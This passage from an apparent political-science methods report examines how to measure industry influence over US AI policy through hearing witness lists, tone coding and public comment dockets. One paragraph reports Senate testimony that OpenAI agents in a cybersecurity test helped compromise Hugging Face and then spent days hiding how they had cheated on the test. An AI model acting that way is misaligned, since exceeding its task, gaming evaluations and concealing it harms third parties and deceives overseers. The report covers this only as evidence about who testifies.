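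- **House Energy and Commerce, 21 May 2025.** The subject was AI regulation. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* names witnesses from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the R Street Institute and an investment firm. The Democrats' witness was Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.
- **House Homeland Security, 12 June 2025.** The subject was securing AI systems, and the earlier count of 36 AI hearings missed it. The witnesses came from Microsoft and three security companies. One of them, Jonathan Dambrot of Cranium AI, warned that a compromised AI agent could carry out attacks "at machine speed", as MeriTalk reported.
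- **Senate Judiciary, 16 September 2025.** The subject was harm from chatbots. Three parents testified, along with Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, and the American Psychological Association.
- **House Judiciary, September 2025.** The subject was whether federal law should override state AI laws. The majority invited two think tank fellows and one from a university. The minority invited Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis.
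- **House Homeland Security, 4 June 2026.** The subject was frontier models and cyber security. House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* lists witnesses from Google, the Frontier Model Forum, which is an industry body that frontier developers set up, and the start-up Corridor Security. The transcript from Hendrix adds Matthew Guariglia, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.
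- **Senate Homeland Security, 30 September 2026.** The subject was attacks by AI agents. The five witnesses, whom Liu names, came from Georgetown University's law school, the industrial security company Dragos and three groups that study the dangers of advanced AI: METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project.

| Hearing | Invited by | Business | Universities | Think tanks and non-profits | Individuals |
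|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, May 2025 | Not stated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House Energy and Commerce, May 2025 | Majority | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| House Energy and Commerce, May 2025 | Minority | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| House Homeland Security, June 2025 | Not stated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2025 | Not stated | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| House Judiciary, September 2025 | Majority | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
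| House Judiciary, September 2025 | Minority | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| House Homeland Security, June 2026 | Not stated | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Senate Homeland Security, September 2026 | Not stated | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **3** | **10** | **3** |

Of the 30 witnesses, 14 (47 percent) came from business, a slightly higher share than at the forums. Two witnesses, Altman and Google's Sandra Joyce, came from frontier developers. Counting Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum would bring that number to five.

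The frontier developers' share of witnesses depends on which hearings are counted. The set excludes a House Homeland Security hearing on AI, cloud and quantum security, transcribed in Rev's *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, because it covered three technologies. Anthropic and Google both sent witnesses to that hearing, so including it would raise the developers' share from two of 30 to four of 34.

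**Majority and minority witnesses**

Witness lists rarely show which party invited each person, so a coder has to look for this in press coverage or members' introductions. The inviting party was clear for only two of the seven hearings. In both, the majority invited three witnesses and the minority invited one.

None of the three majority witnesses at the House Judiciary hearing worked for a company, though Akin Gump reported that all of them favoured overriding state rules. At the Energy and Commerce hearing, two of the three majority witnesses came from business. Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation* quotes the third, Adam Thierer of R Street, urging Congress to adopt a moratorium on state rules. Both hearings gave three places to the majority's side of the argument and one to its opponents, but coding witnesses only by affiliation would make the panels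 look very different.

**One chair's effect**

Senator Josh Hawley chaired both the chatbot hearing and the September 2026 hearing on AI agents. Only one of the ten witnesses at those two hearings came from business, compared with 13 of 20 at the other five. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House.

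Hawley chaired both subcommittees, so critics' access to both depended on him. A count of venues would still treat them as two separate openings for critics because they belong to different committees. If he lost the chairs, the share of witnesses from business at hearings like these could rise from about half to two-thirds without any other change in Congress.

The September 2026 panel also shows that critics can put detailed information on the record when a developer does not attend. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. He said the agents then spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the test. But these critics still belong to a small technical community. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used to work at OpenAI, and groups like METR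 often need developers' cooperation to study unreleased models.

**No unions**

None of the 30 witnesses came from a union, and neither did any of the 21 at the "Oversight of AI" hearings. At the baseline rate, a group of 51 witnesses would include no union representative about 16 percent of the time. Combining the two groups makes chance a less likely explanation, but the absence still isn't strong evidence. Unions were well represented at the 2023 forums, so senators knew of union representatives they could invite.

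### How often the same people and organisations return

In a closed group, the same people should appear repeatedly. A researcher measures this by comparing the number of appearances with the number of different people who appeared.

| | Appearances | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Insight Forums, 2023 | 165 | 161 |
| "Oversight of AI" hearings, 2023–24 | 21 | 21 |
| Seven hearings, 2025–26 | 30 | 29 |
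| **All three** | **216** | **203** |

The lists contain four speakers who attended more than one forum, though Miller wrote that there were only two. Schmidt, Alex Karp of Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association attended the first and the ninth, and Ballantyne attended the second and the eighth.

Across all three sets, Altman appeared three times and 11 other people appeared twice. These 12 people made 25 of the 216 appearances, or 12 percent. If the same 50 people had made all 216 appearances, they would have averaged more than four each.

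Six of the 21 "Oversight of AI" witnesses also attended a forum: Altman, Bengio, Russell, Margaret Mitchell, and the heads of two media associations, Danielle Coffey and Curtis LeGeyt. This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many people the senators were choosing from. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Here the forums are the first catch and the hearings are the second:

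161 × 21 / 6 ≈ 560 people

The true pool is probably larger, because the method assumes that everyone is equally likely to be chosen, but famous people are more likely to be chosen twice. An overlap of six is also too small for a precise estimate, but it suggests a pool of hundreds of people rather than dozens.

The seven hearings in 2025 and 2026 had less overlap. Of the 29 people who testified, only Altman and Smith had appeared in either of the earlier sets.

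Organisations reappear more often than individuals do, because a large company can send someone different each time. Four forum attendees had no current organisation, and the others came from 134 organisations. Across all three sets, Microsoft appeared most often, though its seven appearances were only 3 percent of the 216. Six different people represented it, so a count of individuals alone would miss its lead. OpenAI appeared four times, three of them through Altman, and Google appeared four times with four different people.

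These figures need a baseline for repetition, as the affiliation shares do. Each forum had a different subject, so the hosts had little reason to invite anyone twice. A single committee holding yearly hearings on one programme would probably have more repeats. The Congressional Hearing Database lists a number of appearances for each witness, so it could supply a comparison once someone has established which hearings it covers.

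### What closed meetings do to the record

The forums are better documented than most closed meetings. The hosts published a list of attendees and links to their written statements, so researchers can code who attended. Without a public transcript, they can't reliably code what people said, how long they spoke or what senators asked.

The fourth forum gave 16 people two hours, or an average of seven and a half minutes each. Several people in the room told Miller that the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI had spoken a notable amount. Dominique Harrison, of a think tank on Black communities, said there wasn't enough time to speak again about bias in banking. With a transcript, a researcher could count each speaker's words.

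At the forum on extreme risk, Schumer asked all 17 participants to estimate the probability that AI would end in disaster. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. This would be valuable evidence on whether affiliation predicts opinion, but it comes from the recollection of one participant with strong views on the question.

*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Chuck Schumer's office, names 15 participants, while Miller lists 17. It omits Ballantyne and a China specialist from Georgetown University, perhaps because neither submitted a written statement. Anyone who used the page as an attendance list would wrongly conclude that no union took part and would put the business share of participants at 47 percent instead of 41 percent.

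Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Senators could not ask questions there, and the hosts kept the press out. The hosts argued that experts would challenge one another more candidly in private, and some attendees told Miller that people spoke more freely than at a hearing. Privacy may have made the discussion more candid, but only the people in the room benefited, and nobody else could check what they said.

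Most private meetings leave even less of a record. In late September 2026 President Trump met AI executives at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) shows Trump afterwards with House Speaker Mike Johnson, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and reports that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. That same week, Hawley's subcommittee heard five witnesses, none of them from a frontier developer. A count of hearings includes the subcommittee hearing but not the White House meeting, although the president and the Speaker have far more power over AI policy than a subcommittee does.

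Closed meetings can also favour critics. The planned speakers at Bernie Sanders's private Senate briefing were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Leaving out closed meetings can therefore make industry look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on who hosts them.

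The separate list of closed meetings should give each meeting's host, known guests and any decision that followed. Researchers should also record refusals to testify in public, because a witness list doesn't show whether an absent person refused, as Altman did, or was excluded.

### Whether academics become scarcer as an issue ages

Five of the 21 witnesses (24 percent) in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* were professors. At the seven later hearings, three of the 30 witnesses (10 percent) worked for universities. This decline may mean that AI policy is closing and independent experts are losing their place in it, but the same decline could happen on any issue as it gets older.

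In *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye tested that idea on about 61,000 congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021. Universities reward researchers for original work whether or not politicians want it, so academics often study a problem before Congress notices it. Think tanks and agencies depend on being useful to politicians, so they tend to wait until an issue is established. Dye therefore expected academics to make up a larger share of witnesses when an issue is new than they do later.

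To measure how new an issue was, Dye compared each hearing's summary with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. One measure counted words that had never appeared before. Another measured how often earlier summaries had used the same words. A third used a language model to turn each summary into numbers representing its meaning, then calculated its distance from the average of the previous five Congresses.

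All three measures supported the theory. The predicted academic share was about six percentage points higher for a fairly unfamiliar hearing (a distance of 0.62) than for a fairly familiar one (0.30). Think tanks and federal agencies showed the opposite pattern, so committees were not simply inviting more experts of every kind.

The six-point figure applies to House Science Committee hearings on science and technology, where academics are common. Dye's coefficient of 1.113 for this measure implies that the same change multiplies the odds of an academic witness by about 1.4 (e^(1.113 × 0.32)). Across all hearings, where academics fill roughly 4 percent of witness places, this would raise their share to about 5.5 percent.

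If Dye's effect held for AI, an equally large loss of novelty would reduce the academic share from 24 percent to about 18 percent. The share actually fell to 10 percent, so Dye's effect could explain some of the drop but probably not all. Chance could explain the rest. If universities' true share had been the same in both periods, a drop at least this large would still appear about 17 percent of the time.

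The definitions also differ. Dye counted only researchers at American universities with very high research activity, which would exclude Bengio, who works in Montreal. Leaving him out lowers the earlier share to 19 percent and makes the decline smaller.

The forums offer a cleaner comparison because the same four senators hosted all of them within three months. Academics were four of the 17 people at the forum on extreme risk, a subject that was new to Congress. At the four forums on elections, privacy, copyright and national security, subjects on which Congress has decades of experience, academics were three of 74. Dye's theory predicts this difference, although the hosts may also have had other reasons for their choices.

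Think tanks supplied one of the 21 earlier witnesses and four of the 30 later ones, which matches the theory. Under the theory, federal agencies' share of witnesses should also have grown, but no federal official testified at any of these hearings. This may be because no agency has clear responsibility for frontier AI, so none has needed to build expertise in it or defend a programme.

Dye's theory makes no prediction about companies, but their share of witnesses is the better test of whether industry is taking over. That share fell from 57 percent at the "Oversight of AI" hearings to 47 percent at the later ones. The drop is too small to show that industry's role is shrinking, but it doesn't support the idea that companies have been replacing academics. Most of the places academics lost went to think tanks, campaign groups, AI safety organisations and parents.

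## Coding the tone of hearings and press coverage

Researchers code tone as well as witness lists because a committee can fill a panel with executives and still treat their companies harshly. Tone is the hardest of the four indicators to apply to AI, because frontier developers often call their own products dangerous. Baumgartner and Jones designed their coding rule for industries such as nuclear power, whose leaders didn't want their product described that way.

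### The industry leader rule

Baumgartner and Jones coded an article's title as favourable if it would please an industry leader, critical if it would displease one, and without tone if it would do neither. To take two invented examples, "Cheap Power for the Farm Belt" would have pleased a reactor maker in 1955, and "Who Will Bury the Waste?" would have displeased one.

A title takes seconds to code, so a small team can cover several decades. The rule also has every coder judge from the same standpoint, which avoids arguments about whether a gloomy article is really critical.

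Besides their press and hearing indexes, Baumgartner and Jones collected data on the underlying social or economic problem, which they called "reality checks". Coverage can become more critical because accidents have become more common, even if nobody has changed their mind about who should be in charge. A study of AI needs a similar check, such as a yearly count of known incidents.

Baumgartner and Jones also argued that every policy has competing images but that public attention tends to settle on one at a time. If so, a single scale from favourable to critical describes the debate well, but with AI, the same people often hold favourable and critical images at once.

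### Where the rule fails for AI

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Office of Rep. Min posted a news report of the April 2026 House roundtable, where many members were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model. Anthropic itself had raised the alarm and limited Mythos to selected customers because the model could apparently break into banks and government agencies.

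An article about that danger would count as critical under the industry leader rule, even though Anthropic still decided who could use the model. But Anthropic's warning could backfire if legislators conclude that such decisions are too important to leave to a company.

Praise for AI is just as ambiguous. At the same roundtable, Representative Maxwell Frost was optimistic that AI could cure diseases and boost the economy, but feared that Congress would fail to set guardrails. The Trump administration promotes AI and opposes most regulation of it, but also wants technology companies to pay the energy costs of their data centres, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026).

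It is also unclear which industry leader the coder should imagine. Legis1's article covers a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on 3 March 2026 titled "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". Three of the four witnesses came from Rad AI, Agility Robotics and Siemens, and none came from a frontier developer. The Siemens witness, Brittany Ng, asked lawmakers to distinguish industrial AI from consumer AI in any rules. Siemens would probably be pleased with the title. A developer raising money on the promise of transformative AI might dislike "less hype", and could be worse off if Congress exempted factory systems and focused on general-purpose models.

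### Separate codes for the technology and for control

Two separate codes solve most of these problems:

- **Technology:** favourable if the item presents AI as mainly beneficial, critical if it presents AI as mainly harmful or dangerous, and otherwise neither.
- **Control:** supportive if the item favours leaving the main decisions about frontier AI to developers and the specialists and officials close to them, challenging if it favours giving others binding power over those decisions, and otherwise neither.

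Coders mark a warning about AI as critical on technology, but give it a control code only if it also concerns who should decide. Voluntary standards count as supportive. Liability, independent licensing and binding state laws count as challenging, even when a developer endorses them, because coders can't judge motives reliably. A proposal for federal law to override state rules is supportive if nothing binding would replace those rules.

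Criticism of a single company belongs in a separate column, because a scandal at OpenAI might only send its customers to Anthropic and leave developers as a group with as much control as before.

The next table applies the original rule and both new codes to ten titles from 2025 and 2026. Three are titles of hearings or roundtables, and the others are headlines from news reports and committee announcements.

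| Year | Title | Industry leader | Technology | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory "squeeze" on AI innovation | Pleased | Favourable | Supportive |
| 2025 | Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence | Pleased | Favourable | Neither |
| 2025 | AI've Got a Plan (Senate hearing) | Neither | Neither | Neither |
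| 2026 | Less Hype, More Help (Senate hearing) | Pleased | Favourable | Neither |
| 2026 | Artificial Intelligence and American Power (House roundtable) | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 2026 | Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI. Angst and fears of "destruction" followed | Displeased | Critical | Neither |
| 2026 | AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress | Displeased | Critical | Neither |
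| 2026 | Senators debate liability for "rogue" AI agents | Displeased | Critical | Challenging |
| 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Face Tough Questions | Displeased | Neither | Challenging |
| 2026 | Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House | Neither | Neither | Challenging |

Four titles would displease an industry leader, but only two of them challenge developers' control. The other two express fear of the technology without implying that anyone else should take charge of it. The headline about executives at the White House is the table's most direct criticism of a closed group, but it can't be coded clearly under the original rule because an executive might enjoy the attention and dislike the implication. These ten titles are test cases, so they can't show how common each kind is.

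None of the three hearing and roundtable titles indicates anything about control. Committees often choose bland or cheerful names, so for hearings the coder also has to read the opening statements. At "AI've Got a Plan" in September 2025, for example, the chair, Senator Ted Budd, warned against "needless overregulation", so his position counts as supportive.

The roundtable shows how far a title and a headline can diverge. The committee's title was neutral and the headline was about destruction, although both referred to the same meeting. Speakers disagreed too:

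- Representative Eric Burlison praised the industry and compared one company's factory automation to *Star Trek*.
- Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", which is critical on technology only.
- Robert Atkinson, of a technology think tank, did not expect AI to kill people but wanted the government to fund safety research.
- Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that constituents wanted protection from them and not from companies. This is a challenge on control with no alarm about the technology.

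An average of these four positions would be meaningless, so it is better to code each speaker separately and report how many fall into each category.

### Whether a hearing explores or takes a side

Researchers can also code hearings by the kind of information the committee wanted, rather than by whether they are good or bad for an industry. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, coded 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of those Congress held in that period. They gave each hearing two codes based on its published summary.

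A hearing's purpose was to examine a problem, to check how an agency was carrying out an existing policy, or to consider a proposed solution. Its stance was either positional or exploratory. A positional hearing presented one side of a debate, and its summary typically contained phrases such as "objections to", "need for" or "negative impact of". An exploratory hearing presented more than one side, even if only one witness disagreed with the rest, or gave analysis without personal opinions. Its summary typically contained phrases such as "discusses", "analysis of" and "differing views on".

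| Issue | Hearings | Average witnesses | About a proposed solution | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 21,830 | 11 | 44% | 69% |
| Science and technology | 309 | 8 | 31% | 71% |
| Energy | 940 | 12 | 43% | 75% |
| Defence | 2,873 | 9 | 47% | 81% |
| Banking and commerce | 1,872 | 9 | 30% | 55% |

Science and technology is the natural baseline for AI. Fewer than a third of science and technology hearings considered a proposed solution, so a run of AI hearings without concrete proposals would be normal. The share that considered a solution fell by about four percentage points with each two-year Congress, while the share that was exploratory rose by about two. Both trends are rough, because 309 hearings over 20 Congresses is only about 15 per Congress.

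One-sided hearings can do damage even when everyone means well. Lewallen and colleagues describe a Senate hearing on a human trafficking bill where four senators and four campaigners all supported it, and none discussed its text in much detail. Democrats noticed a restriction on abortion funding only when the bill was about to reach the Senate floor, and a long partisan fight followed. A panel on AI whose members all agree can miss problems in the same way.

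An exploratory hearing isn't necessarily open to outsiders. Defence hearings were the most exploratory, yet most witnesses at the Armed Services committees are federal officials. A hearing with four engineers from one company would also count as exploratory if they explained a model neutrally.

The single-dissenter rule causes another difficulty. The September 2025 House hearing on state AI laws, for example, would count as exploratory despite its three-to-one panel. The "Less Hype, More Help" hearing might too, because Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed out that the United States had missed its 2019 goal of doubling AI research funding. But Muro was asking for more public support for AI, not for someone else to control it. For AI hearings, the share of witnesses who challenge developers' control would be more informative than a yes-or-no code for stance.

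The purpose code distinguishes hearings about problems from hearings about solutions, which the tone code does not. Critical hearings about problems can continue for years without consequences, whereas critical hearings about a specific bill put developers' control at more immediate risk. A rise in criticism would therefore be more significant if hearings also shifted from problems to solutions.

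### Coding tone by machine

People can code a few dozen hearings by hand, but there is too much press coverage to code that way. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, found 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in just 12 news outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. Researchers have three main ways to code that much text.

**Sentiment dictionaries**

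A dictionary lists words with positive or negative scores, and a program adds up the scores in each text. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) describes two widely used dictionaries. SentiWordNet covers general vocabulary. The Loughran–McDonald list covers financial language and has separate categories for negative, litigious and uncertain words.

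Coding tone with a dictionary takes little work, and anyone can reproduce the results, but it measures the mood of the words and not the writer's position. Many dictionaries would score the title "Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation" as negative because it contains "warn", "against" and "squeeze", yet it is the only one of the ten titles that supports developers' control.

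**Trained classifiers**

In supervised classification, people label a set of texts, usually hundreds or thousands, and a program learns which features go with each label. It can learn the control code as easily as ordinary sentiment if the examples are good. It also learns the coders' mistakes, and people have to label new examples when vocabulary changes. For example, "agent" was an unremarkable word in AI coverage until companies began releasing systems that act on their own.

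*WIBACong* (2024) applies a more suitable approach to congressional hearings. It detects whether a statement is an argument, identifies the topic, and determines the speaker's stance on that topic. A researcher could therefore measure stance on AI and stance on regulating developers separately, even within one speech.

**Language models with a codebook**

A language model can follow written instructions, so it doesn't need thousands of labelled examples. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) includes a codebook for rating paragraphs from hearings, which explains how a hearing works and then defines three kinds of speech. Opinionated or grandstanding speech includes praising or denouncing someone, taking a policy position, and asking questions only to embarrass a witness. Factual speech includes neutral description and real requests for information. The third kind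 is procedural remarks, which are neither opinionated nor factual.

A codebook for control could be equally short:

- Choose "challenging" if the speaker supports giving a legislature, regulator, court or affected group binding power over how companies build or release general-purpose AI.
- Choose "supportive" if the speaker opposes such power or prefers voluntary measures.
- Choose "neither" if the speaker only describes benefits or dangers. A warning about AI is not in itself a challenge.

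Clear boundaries matter because language models tend to choose the most common category too often, as *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* notes. Six of the ten titles above are coded "neither" on control. A model that always gave that answer would be 60 percent accurate but would miss every challenge to the developers.

The same method could measure how members question different witnesses. *C-QUERI* collects questions and answers to test whether party and majority status affect the tone and content of questioning. For a suspected monopoly, it would be more useful to compare the questions put to developers with those put to their critics. If members ask developers for advice but ask critics to justify themselves, the committee probably favours the developers, even if the witness list is balanced.

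**Checking against human labels**

Whatever the method, people have to label a random sample of texts without seeing the machine's labels. The researcher then reports Cohen's kappa for each category. Challenges to control may be rare, so the sample should include extra texts that are likely to contain them.

Published accuracy figures often measure tasks other than coding tone. Piper and Pearman tested four ways of selecting articles that were really about AI against 100 articles that people had labelled. Their best method had an F1 score of 0.85, where F1 combines the share of selections that were correct with the share of relevant articles found, and 1 is perfect. They also used the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract keywords for each story's moral lesson. Human raters judged 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

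Those results are good, but they don't establish that the models' positive, neutral and negative labels were accurate. The two models also ranked the most common keywords differently, with a similarity of 0.32 for the top ten on a scale where 1 means identical. Two models can both produce relevant keywords and still give different pictures of the coverage, so it is sensible to use more than one.

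Even a fairly accurate model can distort a trend. Suppose it finds 80 percent of critical articles but also labels 10 percent of the others as critical. If the true critical share doubled from 20 to 40 percent, the measured share would rise only from 24 to 38 percent. When human labels have revealed both error rates, a simple formula corrects the result:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

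For the later year this gives (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.40. The correction works only if the error rates stay the same, so each period needs its own human-coded sample.

### Measurements of tone in AI coverage and in Congress

Piper and Pearman compared English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their set included 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 comparison articles, which mentioned AI only in passing or by accident, as in "Air India". Language models labelled each article's sentiment, and a statistical model then estimated how likely an article from each region was to be negative.

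| | Articles about AI | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% negative | 40.8% negative |
| Other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American coverage of AI was more than twice as negative as coverage elsewhere, but almost eight percentage points less negative than other North American news. Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the regional difference reflects a general habit of North American journalism. North American articles about AI were also 15.1 points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, though the gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers accounted for sentiment.

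News reports about science are an even more favourable baseline. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, three models each rated most of these reports positive. How harsh AI coverage seems therefore depends on whether one compares it with science reporting or general news.

The mix of subjects also affects tone. In North America, Piper and Pearman found that AI coverage was most negative when it involved politics, and also leaned negative on media, entertainment and law. It was generally more positive on health care, computer chips, retail and finance. A study of frontier AI should therefore use the same inclusion rule for articles as for hearings. Otherwise, a few months of good news about chip companies could make coverage of the developers look more positive.

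Some of the criticism may be about who controls AI. The lessons most typical of North American stories included "exploitation" and "greed", which are faults of people and companies, not technology. But the keywords don't identify who was at fault or who should decide instead. The data end in September 2024, so they don't cover the press reaction to the incidents of 2026.

Over a longer period, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes how early US reporting often celebrated AI's potential, while later coverage paid more attention to ethical concerns, especially about jobs and surveillance. This resembles the nuclear sequence, in which enthusiasm came before criticism. But concerns about jobs and surveillance are mostly about how organisations use AI, so the change may have put little pressure on the companies that train the most capable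 models.

There is less evidence from Congress. Heonuk Ha, a political scientist interviewed on the Niskanen Center podcast, used a dictionary of positive and negative words to score the tone of summaries of 204 AI bills from 2021 to 2024. More bills presented AI positively than negatively. House bills were more positive than Senate bills, and Democrats' bills were more positive than Republicans'. Ha acknowledged that short summaries may omit important details and that word counts miss context. Bills also differ from hearings, where witnesses and members can argue with each other.

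Chinnu Parinandi's study of state bills, discussed on the same podcast, used human readers to identify bills that protect consumers from AI. Democrats were more interested than Republicans in passing them. The two studies cover different legislatures and years, but together they suggest that the party more positive about AI was also more willing to restrict how companies use it. A single scale from favourable to critical would hide that combination. Leach's themes from the Senate hearings also need both codes, because cures for cancer are a reason to like AI, whereas the claim that heavy regulation would help China is a reason not to restrict its developers.

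## Counting voices in public comment dockets

A docket is the public file of comments an agency receives after asking for views. Committee leaders choose hearing witnesses, but anyone can file a comment. The raw number of comments therefore measures mobilisation, meaning how many people felt strongly enough or received enough prompting to write, rather than access to decision-makers.

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce, asked for comments on AI accountability. Imbue's *The need for trust* reports that 21 percent of the individuals who replied described themselves as artists, although artists make up 1.6 percent of the American workforce. NTIA didn't select the commenters, and artists had reason to worry about jobs and copyright, the main concerns in the docket.

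If no union testifies at a hearing, the committee may not have invited one, whereas unions may be missing from a docket because they did not hear about the request for comments or had nobody free to answer it. But a docket shows who wanted to be heard, which a witness list does not, so the two records are most useful together.

When an agency proposes a binding rule, it must consider public comments before issuing the final version. The three US dockets below were requests for information or comment, which propose no rule, so the agencies had no legal duty to consider the responses.

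### From download to usable list

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 40 federal AI dockets for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Their procedure is a good model, although each step changes who appears to be speaking.

They first searched federal notices for eight terms, including "Frontier Model" and "Open Weight Model", and got 208 results. They kept dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The second condition suits a study of the evidence agencies receive, but a study of policy monopoly should drop it, because a docket that an agency opened and then ignored is relevant evidence.

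Most comments are on Regulations.gov, the government's main docket site, but some are elsewhere or unpublished. Tran and colleagues downloaded some from a separate government site and filed a freedom of information request for another 146. The total came to 13,698 comments.

**Duplicates and form letters**

Campaigns often supply a template that supporters copy or lightly edit. Tran and colleagues cite two letters, one from an animation artist and one from a small business owner with clients in entertainment, that differ only in how the writers describe their work.

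To find such pairs, the researchers compared every comment in a docket with every other, using a measure called normalised Indel similarity. It counts the characters that someone would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (combined length of both texts)

Suppose two letters have 1,000 characters each and differ only in one 80-character sentence. Replacing that sentence takes up to 80 deletions and 80 insertions, so the similarity is at least 1 − 160/2,000 = 0.92. Tran and colleagues treated any pair above 0.90 as near-duplicates, and a manual check of all 47 such pairs supported that threshold.

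They removed the duplicates because earlier research had found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. But a researcher studying mobilisation needs to keep a record of the duplicates. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares, without treating each one as independent technical evidence. Researchers can do the same by listing each template once, with the number of people who sent it.

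Counting comments understates how many organizations sign joint letters. Fifty non-profits that sign one letter appear as a single comment, while a company that writes separately from its trade association appears twice. The dataset should have a separate column for the number of signatories.

**Identifying organisations**

The same organisation may appear as "Google LLC" in one docket and "Google Inc." in another, or under the name of a subsidiary such as DeepMind. Tran and colleagues used a language model to research each name, link subsidiaries to their parents and assign a standard federal industry code. The model was 84 percent accurate on a test set of 100 organisations. The team kept the classifications that the model labelled high-confidence and coded 54 remaining organisations by hand.

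Industry codes classify companies by their main economic activity, so they would probably group OpenAI with many ordinary software firms. A study of frontier AI needs a separate list of frontier developers, as it does for witnesses.

Some employees who comment under their own names represent their employers and others represent only themselves, so coders should apply the same rule as for witnesses.

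**Short comments**

Tran and colleagues also removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of them. After all exclusions, 2,664 comments from only 26 of the 40 dockets remained.

Companies wrote 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other group. These make up 27 percent of the final collection but only 5 percent of the 13,698 comments received.

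### Three American dockets

The first two dockets are NTIA's 2023 request on accountability and its 2024 request on open model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The third is the 2025 request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for views on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

| | Accountability, 2023 | Open weights, 2024 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
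|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,450 | 326 | 10,068 |
| Individuals | 1,262 (87%) | 241 (74%) | 9,313 (93%) |
| Organisations | 186 | 85 | 721–755 |
| Companies | 52 | 30 | At least 265 (technology and venture capital only) |
| Business associations | 31 | 9 | Not separated |
| Universities and research bodies | 27 | 25 | Not separated |
| Non-profits | 76 | 17 | Not separated |
| Business share of all comments | 6% | 12% | At least 3% |
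| Business share of organisations | 45% | 46% | At least 35% |

Four organisations in the 2024 column fit none of the listed types. The 2023 total includes comments from a congressman and the Senate Judiciary Committee, which are not counted as organisations in the table.

**Accountability, 2023**

The figures come from Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?*. Imbue removed duplicates, throwaway comments and deleted entries from the official total of 1,476 comments. It also looked for organisations' comments filed under a personal name.

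Imbue is an AI company that also commented in the docket. It found that 20 corporations had used the phrase "risk-based" when describing the regulation they wanted, and that it was the only one of the 20 to oppose the idea. It therefore had a stake in how readers saw the other companies. Its counts are easier to trust than its judgments about which proposals were good, because it published the dataset and anyone can repeat the count.

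**Open weights, 2024**

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted the comments using respondents' descriptions of themselves. They argue that governments consult the public badly. Part of their funding came from an institute supported by the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the same department as NTIA.

The count of replies to NTIA is weak evidence for the conclusion that the commenters were insiders and not the broad public. Three-quarters of the commenters were individuals, and 81 of those 241 were anonymous. Some anonymous commenters gave a profession, such as artist or systems engineer, but a job title doesn't show whether someone is a policy insider. The request had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, which probably discouraged people with little time or background knowledge. The commenters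 were certainly unrepresentative of the public, but many may have been software developers with no role in policy.

**AI Action Plan, 2025**

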